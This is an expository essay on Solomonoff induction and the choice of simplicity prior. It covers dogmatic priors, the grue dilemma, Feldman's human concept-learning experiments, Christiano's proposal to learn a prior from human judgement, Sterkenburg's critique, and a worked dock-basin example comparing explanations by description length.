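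While the agent obeys, this environment and the ordinary one produce identical observations, so the belief in punishment never weakens. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the prior's designer sets a threshold of 0.001, the belief stays at 99.9 per cent, and the agent keeps obeying as long as it expects an average reward above the threshold. If its task is to guess bits and the rule guesses a third of them correctly, it will keep scoring a third, although coin flips would score a half. Later punishment can't deter an agent that cares only about its next reward. A person brought up to believe that breaking some taboo brings ruin could give an agent a prior like this one.

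Leike and Hutter object that excluding such machines by requiring short translations to and from a standard machine only moves the choice to the standard machine. Their table of translation lengths also suggests that this requirement would not exclude the dogmatic machine, which needs about 10 bits to run the standard one when the threshold is 0.001. To run the dogmatic machine, the standard machine needs descriptions of the dogmatic rule, the threshold and a universal machine, which together are short for a rule like "do nothing". Their other example, an "indifference" prior, makes every action look equally good for a lifetime of m steps. Its machine needs m bits to run the standard one, so a length limit would exclude it for any long lifetime. The human machine would also be excluded, because it would exceed the limit by hundreds of millions of bits.

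The claim that the choice of machine stops mattering with enough data also assumes that somebody can carry out Solomonoff induction. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) starts from the philosopher Nelson Goodman's word "grue", which applies to emeralds that are green if someone has already observed them and blue otherwise. Every emerald seen so far fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", and on some machines the second has the shorter description. The usual defence is that the predictions of any two universal priors almost surely converge as data accumulate. They converge because each prior gives a positive probability to everything that the other does.

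But nobody can compute a universal prior, so the usual advice is to approximate one. By Putnam's argument, every computable predictor gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and these sequences may differ between two approximations. The convergence theorem then no longer applies, and the two may even move towards complete disagreement on the same evidence. For example, if every observed bit is zero, someone who treats each bit as a fair coin flip will keep giving the next zero a probability of one half, while someone who began with even odds between coin flips and endless zeros will soon be almost certain of the next zero. Neth concludes that defenders of Solomonoff induction have to choose between an uncomputable method and approximations that may always depend on the choice of reference machine.

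This affects the human machine because a real person and a real computer searching through short programs are both computable, and no theorem guarantees that they will ever agree. Neth shows only that lasting disagreement is possible, without estimating how likely it is for approximations that anyone would use. A simple precaution is to average two computable predictors with equal weight, since the average's loss never exceeds that of the better predictor by more than one bit. This works for any two approximations someone has in hand, but the average is also computable, so it too fails on some computable sequence.

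## Can human judgement serve as the standard of simplicity?

People judged explanations by how simple they seemed long before anyone measured simplicity by program length, and their judgements often differ from that measure. Yudkowsky thinks people should use program length to correct their judgement. Christiano has instead proposed a predictor that takes its prior from human judgement. Sterkenburg doubts that either kind of simplicity explains why a prediction method works.

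### Rainbows and galaxies

The optics of a rainbow takes years of schooling to understand and very little code to reproduce. A program needs the law of refraction and a loop. It sends parallel rays into a round drop at every height, bends each ray as it enters, reflects it once off the back and bends it again as it leaves. The returning rays bunch together about 42 degrees from the point opposite the sun for red light, and a little under 41 degrees for violet, which makes a coloured arc. (Yudkowsky's dialogue calls this diffraction, but it is almost entirely refraction and reflection.)

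The time people need to learn something is therefore a poor guide to its complexity, and so is the amount of visible detail. The Mandelbrot set, for example, shows new detail however far one zooms in, but it comes from a very simple rule.

The critics who invoked Occam's razor against distant galaxies made a related mistake by counting stars instead of kinds of thing. Adding a line of code means choosing it from many possible lines, and the prior has to divide its weight among them. Running the same line for longer, or with more memory, involves no such choice. A program that already makes stars needs at most about 37 more bits to make a hundred billion of them.

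Stating where each star is would take far more bits. At 100 bits per position, a hundred billion stars would take 10¹³ bits. But explaining the hazy patch an observer sees doesn't require the positions, because a vast number of arrangements would look the same through the telescope, and their probabilities add up. The galaxy hypothesis would be improbable only if it required every star to be in one exact place for no reason.

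Blaine applies this to quantum mechanics. Some people reject the theory that every outcome occurs in its own branch of reality because they consider the unseen branches unnecessary. Blaine answers that their alternative needs an extra rule to delete those branches, which saves memory but makes the program longer, and that only the program's length counts against a theory. Ashley is uneasy about having no prejudice at all against enormous universes. Size does add a little length, because the program must also specify where the observer is, but a universe a billion times larger adds only about 30 bits.

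Ashley then looks for another measure of simplicity that would favour the optics. Counting surface details fails because it would make whole human beings far too improbable. She concludes that any workable count of an explanation's inner parts would probably be equivalent to program length. This is a good argument for correcting snap judgements, but it doesn't establish how often they are wrong.

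### What people find simple

Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, tested whether rules that take longer to write are harder for people to learn. His subjects looked at drawings of amoebas that differed in three or four two-valued features, such as the size and shading of their nuclei. A screen showed which amoebas belonged to a new species and which didn't, and it stayed up for five seconds per member of the smaller group. Subjects then classified every amoeba from memory, one at a time. The experiments used 215 people and 41 types of rule.

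Feldman measured a rule's complexity by counting the features mentioned in the shortest formula built from *and*, *or* and *not*. "Large and dark, or large and light" reduces to "large", so its complexity is 1. "Large and dark, or small and light" can't be shortened, so its complexity is 4.

People did worse as complexity rose. They also did better when the smaller group was labelled as the species, even though a rule and its opposite are equally complex. Together these two effects explained about half the variation in performance. Feldman divided the rules into six families by the number of features and the size of the smaller group. Within individual families, complexity alone explained between 37 and 98 per cent of the variation.

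The psychologists Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins had already studied one family in 1961: the six types of rule that divide eight objects into two groups of four. Their subjects found type I easiest, then type II, then types III to V (about equally hard), and type VI hardest. The table gives Feldman's formulas, in which a prime means *not*, a plus sign means *or*, and adjacent letters mean *and*. The last column gives a new calculation that allows one more connective, "either but not both".

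| Type | Feldman's formula | Its length | Length with "either but not both" |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | a′ | 1 | 1 |
| II | ab + a′b′ | 4 | 2 |
| III | a′(bc)′ + ab′c | 6 | 4 |
| IV | a′(bc)′ + ab′c′ | 6 | 5 |
| V | a′(bc)′ + abc | 6 | 3 |
| VI | a(b′c + bc′) + a′(b′c′ + bc) | 10 | 3 |

Feldman says that his lengths precisely predict the order of difficulty, and concludes that difficulty reflects "intrinsic mathematical complexity" rather than a human quirk. The last column makes this hard to accept. With the extra connective, the formula for type VI, which contains the objects with an even number of the three features, is shorter than those for types III and IV, yet people find type VI the hardest of all. So people seem to measure length in a particular language, one that expresses *and* and *or* briefly but needs a long formula for whether a count is odd or even. Most programming languages,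 by contrast, can express type VI very briefly.

Even in Feldman's own language, the match between formula length and difficulty isn't exact. Finding the shortest formula is too hard to do reliably, so he used approximate methods, which missed some of the shortest formulas. Type III shortens to a′c′ + b′c, which has a length of 4, the same as type II, although people find type III harder. The general decline in performance across 41 types is much better evidence than the match on these six.

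Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, called the result important but asked how far it would generalize beyond such rules. Fass and Feldman (2002) extended it to other kinds of concept in *Categorization Under Complexity*. They tested both regular and highly irregular categories in two dimensions, and found that description length gave a good account of how well people learned them. According to *The Simplicity Principle in Human Concept Learning*, most theories of concept learning assumed instead that people store individual examples and don't summarize them at all.

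Chater and Vitányi (2003), in *Simplicity*, also collect evidence from vision. A small ellipse on the retina could come from an ellipse facing the viewer or from a much longer one tilted steeply away, and people see the one facing them. Both shapes are equally simple, but a slight change in the angle of the tilted one would alter its image a great deal, so a description of it has to state the angle more precisely, which takes more bits. Program length would therefore also favor the ellipse that people see.

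Chater and Vitányi also explain why the idea is hard to test. Its predictions depend on how the mind represents what it sees, and psychologists disagree about that. The last column of the table shows how much the representation matters. People may also prefer the simplest pattern they can find and still miss a simpler one. If someone fails to notice that a species always has an even number of features, a researcher can't easily tell whether the rule was complex for them or never occurred to them.

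Scores from language models also depend on the language used, so a rule that is brief to state can score as simple even if people find it hard. Barber and colleagues scored GPT-4's hypotheses by counting the tokens in each English sentence. English has the word "even", so "an even number of the features are present" would count as a simple rule, though Feldman's subjects would struggle to learn it.

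All the amoeba rules use the same few features, so the subject's prior knowledge helps little with any of them. But a lifetime among people makes a god much easier to explain than an equation.

### A prior taken from human judgement

A lifetime's knowledge can also be a reason to trust human judgement. Suppose someone trains a neural network to recognize huskies using photographs in which every husky stands on snow. The network may learn that a picture with a white lower half shows a husky, and then fail on huskies that stand on grass. A person would think this rule absurd, even if she had never seen a husky.

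In 2020 Christiano proposed a way to put that judgement into the prior. *Notes on Learning the Prior* doesn't treat the idea as a complete plan for making AI safe, but finds it instructive to work through. Let Z be a few pages of assumptions about the subject, such as a description of each breed. The procedure has five steps:

1. A person who hasn't studied the old cases judges how plausible Z is. Call this Prior(Z).
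2. The person takes Z as true, looks at one case x at a time, and gives odds for the outcome y.
3. Nobody can answer millions of such questions, so a model f learns to imitate the person's answers, on new cases as well as old ones.
4. A search looks for the Z that makes log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y|x, Z) as large as possible, where the sum runs over the old cases.
5. The model predicts the new cases using the winning Z.

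With the signs reversed and logarithms to base 2, the quantity in step 4 is a number of bits to minimize. The second term is log loss. The first, −log₂ Prior(Z), replaces the length of a program with a person's opinion. Some invented figures show what difference that makes:

| Z | −log₂ Prior(Z) | Loss per photograph | Total after 100 | Total after 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A husky is a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog | 2 | 0.1 | 12 | 102 |
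| A husky is any picture with a white lower half | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| A husky is a wolf-like dog, and the ones in this collection stand on snow | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The plain description falls behind the white-pixel rule after 180 photographs, so a sensible prior can't make up for predictions that keep being slightly worse. It helps that the person can also think of the hypothesis in the third row, which predicts the old photographs perfectly, as the white-pixel rule does, but doesn't lead her to expect snow in the new ones. Only the prior can separate these two hypotheses on the old data, and here it favors the third row by 10 bits. A prior based on program length might well favor the white-pixel rule, because describing a wolf-like dog in terms of pixels takes a lot of code.

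One of Ashley's arguments supports this use of human judgement. Blaine points out that Solomonoff induction already contains a copy of Ashley, thinking whatever she thinks. Ashley answers that natural selection produced humans, yet population genetics doesn't explain how intelligence works. Similarly, if the inductor predicts well because it gives more weight to programs that reason well, the principles of good reasoning are in those programs, not in the rule that weights them. Blaine agrees that Solomonoff induction may lead to good reasoning without containing all of it. Christiano has a more practical worry, that reasoners with better priors could take over a predictor that starts with a poor prior, as in the argument about simulated universes.

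The procedure is difficult for the person because she has to decide whether a page of assumptions deserves a probability of one in a million or one in a billion, a difference of about 10 bits. She may find it easier to compare two pages directly. The prejudices of her upbringing also affect her judgement.

The length of Z is a harder problem. To compete with an ordinary network, Z may have to hold about as much information as the network's weights. Llama 2's weights take up 14 gigabytes, and a person reading that much plain text at 250 words a minute would need nearly eighteen years without a break. Christiano hoped that AI systems could help people judge a long Z by debating it and citing only the small parts that matter. The result would then depend on what people find plausible and on how well they can judge such debates.

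### Does simplicity do any work?

Sterkenburg questions an assumption behind both approaches, that a measure of simplicity makes induction succeed. Solomonoff induction is reliable because its sum is never less than any one of its terms, a property called dominance. Dominance requires every predictor to have a positive weight, but doesn't require short programs to have larger weights than long ones.

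For example, one could list all the predictors in any computable order and give the one in place i a weight of 1/(i(i + 1)). These weights add up to 1. The predictor in place 1,000 has a weight of about one in a million, so the mixture can never fall more than about 20 bits behind it, however long that predictor's program is. Sterkenburg therefore concludes that Occam's razor adds nothing to dominance.

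Blaine gives a proof that seems to restore Occam's razor. Weights can't add up to more than 1, so at most 99 programs can have a weight of 1 per cent each if every other program is to have some weight too. Any other threshold also has a finite limit. As long as only finitely many programs have each level of complexity, the weights must shrink towards zero as complexity increases. But Ashley notices that any way of counting complications would give this result, even one that counted "surface wheels and gears". Blaine replies only that Yudkowsky thought of the argument while studying Solomonoff induction. A commenter on *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (Yudkowsky, 2021), a later posting of the dialogue, complains that Ashley deserved a proper answer.

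She did, because the proof establishes nothing about any two particular hypotheses. One could move a billion-bit program to the front of the list, and the weights would still shrink in the long run.

The choice of list matters most when data are scarce. If the predictor that suits the data is 1,000th on the list, the mixture may lose 20 bits before it catches up. If the predictor is at position 2^(1,000,000), the mixture may lose two million bits. A preference for short programs limits this loss whenever the suitable predictor has a short program. The preference is also hard to avoid, because no weighting that itself has a short program can give long programs much more weight than this preference does. So simplicity matters somewhat when the record is finite. Sterkenburg objects that the theory gives no reason to prefer one machine's measure of length to another's.

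He is equally doubtful about the practical advice to approximate Solomonoff induction, because for any computable method, someone could build a reference machine on which that method counts as an approximation. Every predictor also assigns higher probability to what is simple by its own measure, since one can always read high probability as short description. Without a reason to favour a particular measure, the advice amounts to including as many hypotheses as possible.

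Sterkenburg's example is a 2025 study by Mingard and colleagues. They found that a certain kind of neural network with randomly chosen weights is likely to compute functions that a standard compression algorithm can shorten, and they suggested exploring links with Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg accepts that the finding may be significant, but he thinks it identifies one particular bias and that researchers still have to work out which data that bias suits.

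Feldman's results describe a bias in human judgement towards rules that are short in *and*, *or* and *not*. Whether that bias helps also depends on the world. Another commenter on the 2021 posting defends program length by its track record. He doesn't think anyone has proved that shorter programs are more likely to be right, but he says that rules of thumb of this kind have worked fairly well, and generally better when "simpler" was closer to "shorter program" than to "seems simple to a naive human". He offers no count of cases, but a track record is the right kind of support for a preference that no theorem can justify.

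### Where the two rankings part

Let b be everything a person already knows and can do. For her, the length of a hypothesis h is roughly K(h|b), while its program length is K(h). The difference, K(h) − K(h|b), is how much b shortens the description. If this difference is the same for two rival hypotheses, the same one is shorter for her and for the plain machine, by the same margin. The amoeba rules are close to this case, except that she and the machine use different languages. Two explanations that both involve ordinary people are also close to it, because the length they share cancels.

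Human judgement and description length rank hypotheses differently when people already have more of one hypothesis's description than of another's. A familiar agent seems simple because upbringing and biology have already supplied almost all of its description, while an unfamiliar equation seems complex because they have supplied hardly any. Whether it is fair to leave out the familiar part depends on how much of the description the rest of the record already requires, which was more for Lincoln than for Jehovah.

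The commenter who defended program length offers a rule for comparing two explanations of the same observations. If one can credibly judge which would have the shorter program, after shortening both as far as possible, one should prefer that explanation. Combined with the points about prepaid descriptions and about kinds and objects, this gives a check that a reader can do on paper:

1. Write down the observations, and make both explanations predict them in the same detail.
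2. Mark everything a listener must already understand, and cross out what the rest of the record requires anyway.
3. Estimate the length of what remains. Count new rules and new kinds of thing, and ignore how many objects there are.
4. Add each explanation's log loss on the observations.
5. If the lead is smaller than the uncertainty about the lengths, collect more observations.

Suppose the water in a dock basin by the sea rises and falls twice a day, and somebody notes the time of each high water to the nearest ten minutes. In 30 days there are 58 of them, each about 12 hours and 25 minutes after the last. One explanation is "A keeper opens the sluice." The other is "The basin leaks, so it follows the tide." The program lengths below are invented, and the sentences count 8 bits per character:

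| Bits | Keeper | Leak |
|---|---|---|
| Telling a person | 208 | 320 |
| Writing a program from nothing | 600,000,300 | 5,200 |
| Adding to a program that already predicts the harbour | 300 | 200 |
| Log loss on 58 high waters | 358 | 58 |
| Last two rows together | 658 | 258 |

Step 2 removes the descriptions of the human mind and the sea from the comparison, because the record of a working harbour already contains people and tides. The keeper hypothesis then has to specify only who he is, where the sluice is and that he opens it twice a day, while the leak hypothesis has to specify where the hole is and how fast water gets through. These remaining descriptions are the right ones to compare, rather than the English sentences, of which the keeper's is shorter, or the programs written from nothing, of which the keeper's is almost 600 million bits longer because it has to include a human mind.

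The sentence about the keeper leaves out when he opens the sluice. If he is equally likely to open it in any ten-minute slot of a 12-hour period, the keeper hypothesis gives the correct slot a probability of 1/72 and loses 6.2 bits at each high water. The tide sets the timing of the leak, so if the leak hypothesis gives the correct slot a probability of one half, it loses one bit each time. The leak's 100-bit lead in length rests on guesses, but the observations add another 300 bits to that lead.

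The keeper hypothesis would do better if he had a timetable that moves 12 hours and 25 minutes each time. If the timetable takes 100 bits and predicts as well as the leak, his total falls to 458, which is still 200 more than the leak's. Replacing him with a spirit who lives in the water would make the total much higher. If turning a human model into the spirit takes the 20,000 bits allowed earlier for Jehovah, the spirit's total would be far above the leak's even with a perfect timetable.

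In many real disputes, nobody can say which explanation has the shorter program, and the commenter would then fall back on other rules of thumb. A clear judgement can also be wrong, because a shorter program may exist that nobody has found. For example, Feldman's formula for type III wasn't the shortest, even though it involved only three features.
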